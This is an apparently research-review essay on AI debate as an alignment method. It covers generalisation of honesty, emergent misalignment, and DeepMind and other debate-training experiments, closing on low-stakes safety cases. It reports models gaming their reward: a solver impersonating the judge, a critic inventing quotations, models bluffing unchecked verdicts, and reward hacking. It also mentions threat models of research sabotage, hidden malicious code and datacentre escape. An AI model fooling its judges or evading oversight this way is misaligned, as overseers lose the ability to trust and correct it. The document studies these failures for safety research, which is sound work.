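1. Models trained to imitate people's judgements score many candidate instructions, and the search keeps the best.
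2. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs.
3. A model trains on those labels and then labels the rest.

"A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white at the bottom" fit the old photographs equally well, so the second term is the same for both. If people find the first description a thousand times more plausible, its score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. The final model never has to extrapolate, because it trains on the same kind of photograph it will label.

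For the supplier, z would be something like a guide to takeovers that explains thousands of past cases. A buyer who had absorbed the guide could see for themselves that the managers were likely to leave, so the forecast would no longer need a separate argument tracing it back to those cases.

It is hard to find a form for z that can hold everything a network has learned and that people can still understand. A text might be impractically long, and Barnes suggests that debate could help people use it, so the method would supplement debate rather than replace it. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. It's much less clear how anyone would write instructions for predicting how a protein folds than for vision tasks, which people are good at.

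Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. Someone might label the snow detector "husky detector", and the network would still perform perfectly on the old photographs. People could reject the label after seeing that ears, tail and coat don't affect the detector. But nobody knows whether such notes could explain everything in a large network. Barnes, who called the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", also warns that people who look for features they can describe may not match unconscious pattern recognition, which would bring back part of the disadvantage the method was supposed to remove.

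### From easy questions to hard ones

A developer who doesn't use a special method has to rely on the generalisation that ordinary training gives. Researchers have tested a related kind, from easy questions to hard ones, and their results conflict. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies from 2024 that encouraged hopes like Pfau's. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems in the same domain as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues found that models trained on easy tasks didn't necessarily improve on hard ones, but that reward models, which score other models' answers, could generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. The result on reward models is more interesting for debate, since a judge model also scores what others produce.

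Kordi and colleagues then ran a finer test on six benchmarks, estimating each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. They sorted each benchmark into ten difficulty bins, trained a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the others. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training helped most on neighbouring bins, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Sometimes the model did worse than it had before training. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on other easy bins, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range.

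The study used small models trained on worked answers rather than by reinforcement learning, and it measured accuracy, not honesty. Difficulty also differs from checkability, since a puzzle that is hard for a model can have a one-line solution that is simple to check, while some questions are easy to answer but very hard to check. Kordi and colleagues found that even human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, mostly had little correlation with how hard questions were for models. So the results don't show how far honesty would carry over from checkable questions, but they do weaken the general presumption that a model trained at one end of a range will behave well at the other.

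Weak-to-strong studies more closely resemble people supervising a system that knows more than they do. A weaker model labels the data, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Burns and colleagues started this line of work in 2023. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), early studies showed that the student could surpass its teacher but still fell short of models trained on true labels. For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and a model trained on true labels 80%, the student has made up half of the teacher's 20-point shortfall. The remaining 10 points may partly reflect mistakes the student copied from the teacher, which is Barnes's worry about human-like answers.

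*Trust Functions* tries to close the gap by learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. Even if it closed the gap completely on a benchmark, the developer could not measure the gap on uncheckable questions, because that requires true labels and there are none.

### When the uncheckable answer pays

In those studies the training signal was at worst noisy. A developer who uses debate for checkable questions and ordinary rewards for everything else may create a worse signal, one that rewards bluffing. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when such a signal leads a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether a short program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which earns a reward without being checked.

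Suppose "correct" always pays b and a confirmed bug report pays r, and that the model's reports succeed with probability p. On a buggy program, honesty pays more on average if

p × r / b > 1.

One of their code models started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a bug report had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked verdict. In seven settings covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere. Runs below the threshold usually did, although a model that started only slightly below it could escape if it improved quickly enough at finding proofs or bugs. In one of the logic settings, a simple probe could still read the right answer from the network's internal state after the model had stopped giving it.

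The same inequality applies when the unchecked verdict is "I don't know", as it was in the mathematics setting. A model that is rewarded enough for that answer stops trying. Narrow debate depends on systems that decline the right questions, so a developer has to set this reward carefully.

The results when the reward for honesty was too high matter even more for generalisation. With p × r / b at 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct. Rewards on buggy programs had taught them to call correct programs "buggy" too, rather than to tell the truth. This is a clear example of models learning the wrong lesson from rewards for honest behaviour, though these were small models on short tasks with two possible verdicts, and a debater has far more ways to answer.

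### Bad behaviour that spreads

There is much more evidence about how bad behaviour spreads. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have since produced it by training models on wrong advice in many fields. The paper also reports cases caused by reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole in the task. These occurred both on harmless tasks and in the reinforcement learning of production models.

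Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on thirteen such datasets. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and left out items from the same field as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, but not after training on matching good advice.

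Training a model on bad advice in one domain can also make it less honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Its score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

If a judge repeatedly rewards convincing falsehoods on some questions, the damage may spread to others. This favours developers who leave out questions that debate can't handle over rivals who train on them with a judge that models can fool. It is less clear how much error it takes to cause this. *Persona Features* reports that whether a mixture of good and bad data produces broad misalignment depends on the share that is bad, so a judge who is only occasionally wrong might do little harm.

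The findings give some support to the reverse idea, that narrow honesty would spread just as readily, because they show that narrow training can shift a model's broad tendencies. The steering experiment also restored honesty in the misaligned Llama by adding a single "honesty" direction, taken from the original model, to its internal activations. This raised its MASK score to as much as 79.4%, well above the original model's starting score. If a model has something like a common honesty setting, debate training might turn it up.

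But the controls with good answers can't confirm this. Most of the models showed hardly any of the misbehaviour being tested to begin with, so training on good answers had almost no room to improve them. *Persona Features* reports that training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. That looks like good behaviour spreading, but the examples may only have restored the model's earlier behaviour, which is probably easier than teaching it something new.

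Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a further reason for caution. They trained one 14-billion-parameter model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

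Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found that trained models misbehaved less on prompts further from the training data. They measured the distance of 822 test prompts in the original model's internal representation. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73. Putting the same content in a different format, such as code instead of advice, cut the effect by about half on average. A direction that captures misalignment in one model may not work in another. For example, removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its misalignment worse.

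If honesty generalizes in the same way, a model trained through debate will be honest on questions that resemble the debates and less honest on those that don't. Questions without a checkable argument are likely to be among the dissimilar ones. A deployed system also answers in ordinary conversation instead of debating, and that change of format alone might make it less honest.

The most direct evidence that honesty carries over comes from a different kind of training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, a 2025 method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then became more willing to admit to hidden, misaligned objectives, even in adversarial tests. The training therefore transferred from easily checked mistakes to something much more important. However, it concerns only what models admit when asked, and a model can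 admit only to what it recognises as wrong. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding test for debate, which would train a model on checkable questions and measure its honesty on questions that debate can't settle.

### What a safety case could still claim

The safety case sketch limits the error rate on the kind of question that the system debates in training. Suppose that limit is 1%, and that one question in ten that users ask is outside the debated kind. The proven limit on the overall error rate is then

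0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%,

because nothing rules out a wrong answer to every question in the last tenth. The true rate may be far lower. To claim 2% overall, the developer would need evidence that the system is wrong on no more than 11% of the undebated questions, and debate theory doesn't supply any.

Online training doesn't fix this, because it requires a reward for the new questions. Where debate can't provide one, the developer would be correcting the system with the same unreliable judgement that debate was meant to replace. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* treats the ordinary shift from training to deployment as a fairly minor problem, since a developer can keep training on whatever users ask, but that only helps with questions for which there is a reliable reward.

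The paper distinguishes a true task, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, from a training proxy, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. Although the two look similar, a model could master the proxy and learn only what those tests measure. To find out whether the skill carried over, people would have to judge the experiments the model designs, and if they could do that reliably, they wouldn't need the proxy. The paper proposes two solutions. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict it, or they could find a way to evaluate the true task. A better debate protocol would be an example of the second, but it would help by making more questions checkable.

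Until then, a developer can collect evidence from questions that the judges can't check but others can. The paper suggests tasks that an expert can assess and a non-expert can't, and research problems solved after the model's training data ended. A developer could run debate training with non-expert judges, keep such questions out of the debates, and compare the model's answers to them with the experts' answers or the published results. If the model made no errors on 300 randomly chosen questions, the developer could be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that sort was below about 1%.

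Testing the model's honesty on a sample of questions would give useful evidence, much better than a general impression that models generalise well. But the result would apply only to questions like those in the sample, and only if the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Somebody must be able to confirm the answer to every question in the sample, so the test leaves out the questions that no expert can check.

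## What debate training has achieved and what it costs

Most early debate experiments with language models tested whether reading a debate helps a judge pick the right answer. The safety case depends instead on whether rewarding a model for winning debates makes its own answers more accurate. Researchers only began to test this on capable models in 2026.

The studies from 2022 to 2024 mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve people's answers. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results by hiding the text from the judge, so that debaters could help by quoting it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debaters who had no hidden text to quote, and found mixed results. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from debaters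 finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. This setup imitates a company using its previous model to supervise the next one. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

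A single model played both debaters. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate, so if six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The team compared this with training Alice on the judge's verdicts without Bob. They also trained a model on the answer key, which gives a rough idea of what a perfect judge could achieve.

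On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by not having the key. This is a gain of only two percentage points, and the 45% is quite uncertain because the team trained only one model on the key. If the true peak for that method were 75.9%, the bottom of the reported range, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the loss. The researchers also warn that they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes their statistics look more certain than they are.

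Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. After Alice's accuracy peaked, it fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, she didn't develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer working on questions without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so avoiding the collapse matters more than the extra two points.

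Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to fool it even faster. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The experiment also provides some of the evidence on convergence that the safety case sketch requires. The team matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other. Both improved at first, but after about 40% of the training neither was clearly getting better. They also didn't cycle through strategies, with each new one losing to an old one.

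But levelling off did not mean that Bob had reached the limit of his ability. When the researchers separately trained him on the answer key, he learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy, or changed too little in response to his arguments, for him to learn from. A plateau in debate training may therefore reflect the judge's limits, which is a problem for a safety case that treats a plateau as a sign of good play.

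The team also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. The researchers call this a mild test. A model that starts out following a bad instruction will drop it if honesty earns more reward, but a model that is exploration hacking deliberately avoids whatever would earn more. In their post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that debate training has to start before the debaters are misaligned enough to collude.

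Even the debate-trained model got about 25% of the problems wrong, and every wrong answer counts as an error under the sketch's strict definition of honesty. Most of these errors reflect the model's limited ability, since a model trained on the answer key still got about 23% wrong. A system could lower its error rate by declining problems it can't solve, but Alice's instructions stated that every problem was solvable. The experiment did not test whether debate teaches a model when to decline, an ability that narrow debate depends on.

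### Critics who fool the judge

In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew longer, the judge favoured long critiques, and Bob soon won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The team fixed this by limiting Bob's visible critique to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, while leaving his private reasoning unlimited. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that debate training with current models and protocols leads by default to judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, unless developers restrict the players.

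The word limit also restricts what debate can check. Suppose Bob finds a subtle error that takes 400 words to explain. The question is checkable in principle, because a debater with realistic computing power has found the flaw, but Bob can't explain it within the limit.

Bob did not become honest within the limit either. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which was useful, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The researchers had told him to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward by beating Alice.

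Bob behaved worse when the judge was weaker. The team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and Alice's accuracy rose to nearly the level achieved with the normal judge and no reply. She also began writing in capital letters and making accusations against Bob.

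A separate group reported similar problems in July 2026. They trained Qwen3-30B debaters on school competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the run they presented, which used a single random seed, the proposed solutions became more accurate, ending between those of a model trained without a critic and those of one trained on the answer key. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the methods differed little in accuracy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the group had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

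Solutions can improve even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on which answers receive more reward, not on whether the judge is usually right. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The risk is that the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects both kinds equally often, and the reward then no longer favours correct solutions.

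Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as he can whatever the facts. They mostly care about Alice's first answer, the only part of the debate that the deployed system keeps.

This defence would be more convincing if Bob were a separate model. In their experiment, Alice and Bob share weights, so the system a company deployed would also have practised misleading a judge. Training a model to mislead in one setting can make it less honest in others, and the team measured only its accuracy at mathematics. Separate weights would reduce this risk but double the memory needed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton note.

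The experiment also suggests that tricks for fooling a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. With a smaller set of training problems, a model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. When a model was trained on an LLM judge's reward instead, that reward carried over to new problems much better. One explanation is that the same trick may fool a judge on many questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. The researchers therefore think that a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could have a disproportionate effect on training. This gives developers another reason to keep such questions out of debate training.

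### Whether the critic needs training

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied how much of debate's benefit comes from training the critic. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then read each exchange and scored how likely the solution was to be right. Instead of training any models, the group imitated training by choosing the highest-scoring of several randomly drawn solutions, a method called best-of-n.

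The strength of this imitation training depends on n. If a solution has rank k among N solutions, where the highest-scoring one has rank N, the chance of choosing it is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, each has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1, and the top-scoring one has about an 18% chance when n = 10. The group could apply the same calculation to the critic, who picks the critique that lowers the score most, and so vary the pressure on each side separately.

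The experiment used 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 usually failed them. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply helped further. On the puzzles, selecting by score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and both additions raised it further. On the proofs, the critic helped but the reply made results worse, and giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

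Choosing stronger critiques made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three. An ordinary critic given only instructions seemed to be enough. The group calls this result inconclusive because their estimates get noisier as they apply more pressure.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The results may differ because choosing the best of ten solutions changes a model's behaviour much less than thousands of training steps do. With best-of-ten, Alice may not have learned how to get past a fixed critic. Best-of-n also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that works on every question. If this explanation is right, a developer can't save money by using a fixed critic in a long training run.

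One of Arcadia's programming questions comes closer than the other examples to the obfuscated arguments problem. The program searched for the cheapest combination of machines by repeatedly narrowing a range, which works only if the cost falls steadily and then rises. The critic found that rounding could break this pattern. But the method gave the right result on every example the critic tried, and even the strongest critiques ended with the claim that some other example must fail. Although the solution was wrong, choosing stronger critiques made accuracy on this question worse, because the judge was rewarding persuasive critiques when none of them had a proof.

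### Which judges benefit

A critic helps only if the judge uses the criticism well. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming and logic puzzles where the judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy of it could agree or disagree. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. They did not train any of the models.

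*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), published in June, adds mathematics to the comparison. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right answers with its performance on wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
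|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
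| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy. But in mathematics, hearing the proposer defend its answer made every judge worse, so consultancy was easy to beat there. Compared with a judge who sees only the answer, full debate is clearly better in four pairings, about equal in three and worse in one. Where full debate helped, a single critique did about as well.

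Debate helped mainly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. This is the more important improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake. Elasky and colleagues found that debate had this effect only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judges that did not benefit tended to summarise the critic instead. For example, the gpt-oss judge checked the work itself in 67–82% of the cases it got right without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it got right with one.

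Based on their later analysis, Elasky and colleagues think the judges who did benefit were probably "rubber stamping" the critic much of the time. When the critic was wrong, the better Qwen judge's recall on programming, roughly the share of cases it got right, fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Part of this drop comes from harder questions, on which critics are also more likely to be wrong. Rubber stamping is harmless when the critic simply gives its opinion, as it did here, but it would be much more dangerous with a critic like Bob, whose training rewards him for winning.

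A commenter on the June study objected that the setup is a more elaborate grader, not a debate, because the critic is free to agree. The objection is fair, but the experiment still tests whether the judge can benefit from a critic, which debate requires. A judge that can't benefit from a critic trying to be accurate is unlikely to do better with one trying to win.

People may make better judges than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 decisions by humans and more than 75,000 by models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advocate made no significant difference.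 Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The models' results varied widely. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. These results complicate the safety case sketch, which relies on a model to imitate human judges in most debates. A model could agree with people on ordinary questions and still respond to an argument differently than they would.

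The human scores are not high either. People chose the right one of two statements 57.6% of the time, only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. The goal for the 2019 physics debates was more than 90%. Across the debate and group-deliberation conditions, people who afterwards rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. A protocol could use only the confident verdicts, though it would then need more judgements for each usable verdict.

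### Prover-estimator debate in practice

All of these experiments use simple exchanges of argument and criticism. Only Guan and Hou have tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to handle obfuscated arguments. Their test used QuALITY questions and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. One copy of the model was the prover, another was the estimator, and a more capable model, such as GPT-5 mini, settled the final subclaim.

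The estimator and the prover learned hardly anything. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities were often close to 50% even though it could read the text. The prover barely changed from the original model, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou report degenerate strategies in their abstract, but these are hard to see in the training curves, which look more like those of models that never learned to play. They attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, but the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts, any of which could also explain it. They describe two trained baselines but report no results for them, so readers can't tell whether the same models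 would have learned an easier protocol.

The experiment also departed from the theoretical game, in which the estimator tries to minimise the prover's gain. Instead, the estimator learned from the correct labels for each subclaim, which a developer would not have on an uncheckable question. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about whether the protocol could work with capable models. Still, no experiment has shown a positive result for the protocol with the best theoretical answer to obfuscation, and the simple protocols that have produced gains lack its guarantee.

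### Why the questions have known answers

Nearly all these experiments use questions with known answers because researchers need the answers to check whether debate worked. Without the answers, the team at Google DeepMind would have seen only that Alice's reward rose faster without Bob, which would have made debate look worse. Suitable datasets are also hard to find. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several popular ones because too many of their labels were wrong or because the models already answered almost everything correctly.

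The DeepMind experiment shows that a critic can help a weaker judge supervise a stronger model. Using problems with known answers doesn't make this result circular, because the judge had no access to the answer key. It also could not solve a third of the problems itself, so it couldn't check the answers to those problems alone.

But the critic could usually check the answers. Bob learned to separate right solutions from wrong ones when trained on the answer key, and a wrong step in a competition problem is normally short and can be pointed out. These questions are checkable in the sense that narrow debate requires. The results therefore support debate on the questions its defenders want to use it for, but provide almost no evidence about questions where neither debater can find the flaw.

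None of the studies deliberately trained a dishonest debater to build obfuscated arguments either. Judge hacking may also look milder in mathematics than it would elsewhere. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a plausible story. Even in mathematics, their measure counts a solution as correct whenever its final answer is right, so it misses bad reasoning that reaches the right number. That matters for research papers, where readers often need to trust the reasoning.

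The same team plans to try fuzzy tasks next, measuring success against a more powerful model instead of an answer key. This could show whether debate brings a small model closer to that model's judgement. It could not detect errors that both models make, and on questions nobody can check, those errors would go unnoticed.

### What the training costs

None of these studies reports how much extra compute debate training needs to reach a given accuracy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say only that it takes more training steps, requires more complex software and is harder to run. But their settings allow a rough estimate.

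Judging one answer directly takes nine model calls, one for Alice's solution and eight for the judge's verdicts. A debate takes ten because it adds Bob's critique, or eleven if Alice also replies. That is 11–22% more calls, but compute rises by a larger percentage. Alice and Bob both run on the larger model, so adding Bob doubles the number of calls to it.

Training adds a further cost because half of it goes into improving Bob. The program takes a question and either tries several solutions from Alice, each with its own critique, or fixes one solution and tries several critiques from Bob. The paper does not give the number of attempts. With eight, the counts are as follows:

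- Direct training makes 8 calls for solutions and 64 for verdicts, or 72 in total.
- Training Alice in debate makes 8 calls for solutions, 8 for critiques and 64 for verdicts, or 80 in total.
- Training Bob makes 1 call for the solution, 8 for critiques and 64 for verdicts, or 73 in total.

For every eight solutions that Alice learns from, debate uses 153 calls instead of 72, or about 2.1 times as many. It uses 25 calls to the larger model instead of 8, or about 3.1 times as many.

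The real increase could be greater. To keep the two debaters' training stable, the team also cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value. If training then took four times as many steps, debate would need about 8.5 times as many calls in total and 12.5 times as many to the larger model. A lower learning rate doesn't necessarily lengthen training in proportion, so the true figure for this experiment is probably between the earlier estimates and these. None of the estimates include the compute used to update the model's weights or account for the length of each response.

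How much this matters to a company depends on what share of its computing goes into this kind of training. If training against a judge makes up 10% of the cost of developing a model, tripling the cost of that training would raise the total by 20%, and multiplying it by 12.5 would more than double the total. A developer would also have to pay for failed attempts at balancing the game, which may be the larger expense while nobody knows how to stop critics from fooling judges.

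Other published figures are hard to compare. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on some 52,500 calls to the debaters, but that paid for a full tree of possible debates, and training follows only a few paths through such a tree. Guan and Hou needed four days to run 120 rounds of training on their largest model. Neither figure shows how much debate adds to the cost of ordinary training.

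Debate adds no such computation when the system answers users, except through the online training that the safety case sketch requires. If a company debated 1% of its system's answers, each debated answer would need a critique and eight verdicts, adding nine calls per hundred answers. Not counting retraining, that is 9% more calls, but spending would rise by less than 9% because eight of the nine extra calls go to the cheaper judge. Debating every answer would multiply the number of calls by ten. The share of answers a company can afford to debate therefore depends on how quickly it needs to catch and correct a bad answer.

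## Whether AI research inside a company is low-stakes

Continuing to debate a system's answers during deployment helps only if the company can correct the system before its mistakes do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues address this in the last two claims of their safety case sketch. They have to show that the agent's error rate stays below ε while people use it, and that an agent with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. They defend both by arguing that the deployment is low-stakes.

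### What low-stakes means

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. What matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Sorting a company's bug reports would probably qualify, because someone can refile a misplaced report, but managing the company's backups would not, because an agent could delete them all in one step.

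A system that behaved well in training may behave badly when it meets new situations or recognises that training is over. This is hard to rule out, but in a low-stakes setting the developer can accept the damage while retraining the system on the new data. The main difficulty left is finding a reward that favours the right behaviour, which debate is supposed to provide.

Christiano also gave a mathematical version. Imagine an aligned system as capable as the real one. The real system's "regret" is how much worse things turn out than they would have if the aligned system had made every decision. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer might be able to limit regret to

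O(ρk√T + ρε′T),

where the O means "up to a constant factor" and

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, counting its later consequences but assuming that the system behaves well from then on;
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions;
- T is the total number of decisions;
- ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training.

The first term is Christiano's and measures the loss from adapting to new situations. It grows only with the square root of T, so the loss per decision shrinks as deployment goes on. Christiano assumed a perfect reward, but debate sometimes rewards a wrong answer, so Buhl and colleagues add the second term. The loss per decision from this term never shrinks.

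Suppose k is 10 and ε′ is 0.1%, and ignore the constant factor. Over a million decisions, the first term is 10,000ρ and the second is 1,000ρ, so most of the regret comes from adapting. Over ten billion decisions, the first term is 1 million ρ and the second is 10 million ρ. In a long deployment, retraining more often helps much less than lowering the error rate.

Both terms are multiples of ρ, so if one decision could cause a catastrophe, the limit is useless whatever the other numbers are. The proof of the first term covers only a simpler learning problem than training a neural network. Christiano expected something similar to hold for networks, since poor optimisation would hold back the aligned system as well as the real one.

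For AI research, ρ is hard to estimate because it depends on what the company does with the results. A false paper about caching might waste a week, but one reporting that a new test reliably detects deception might lead the company to trust the test and release a dangerous model. Retraining the agent a day later corrects it but doesn't retract the paper or recall the model. So retraining quickly can't make the work low-stakes if the company acts on results before anyone has replicated them.

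### Debating everything the agent does

Buhl and colleagues propose to keep the error rate from drifting by debating every answer from the oracle and every action by the agent. For an action, the debate might be over whether it is the right next step towards answering the research question. The company would retrain the models every k steps with the same reward as before deployment, so a model that had only pretended to be honest in training would gain nothing by dropping the pretence later. The updates would also have to reach every copy of the model, and the developer may need evidence that the agent can't switch the retraining off.

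The company checks the finished paper more strictly. It trains another version of the model as a "checker", which answers questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The checker debates the paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

Suppose each debate has a 30% chance of missing a false claim. Ten independent debates would all miss it only about 6 times in a million. But if each debate wrongly fails a sound paper 5% of the time, a company that rejects any paper that fails a debate would reject about 40% of its sound ones. And if the judge has a blind spot that covers the false claim, all ten debates will miss it.

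The same weakness affects online training as a whole. In Google DeepMind's experiment without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. If debate training failed this way during deployment, each update would make the agent worse. Developers still have to limit the length of a critique to stop it from fooling the judge, so it seems premature to say, as a commenter on Christiano's post later did, that existing techniques had more or less solved low-stakes alignment.

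Buhl and colleagues also leave open what counts as an "action". If every command is an action, the company has to hold an enormous number of debates about steps that mean little on their own. Treating a whole experiment as one action requires fewer debates, but each action can do more damage. A developer who chooses larger actions therefore lowers T but raises ρ.

### How many bad actions sabotage takes

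The fourth claim concerns harm. Buhl and colleagues don't know where the judges fail or what the resulting errors would do, so they treat every error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. The agent could sabotage research, hide malicious code in its output or escape from the datacentre. They work through only research sabotage, and say a similar argument might cover the other two.

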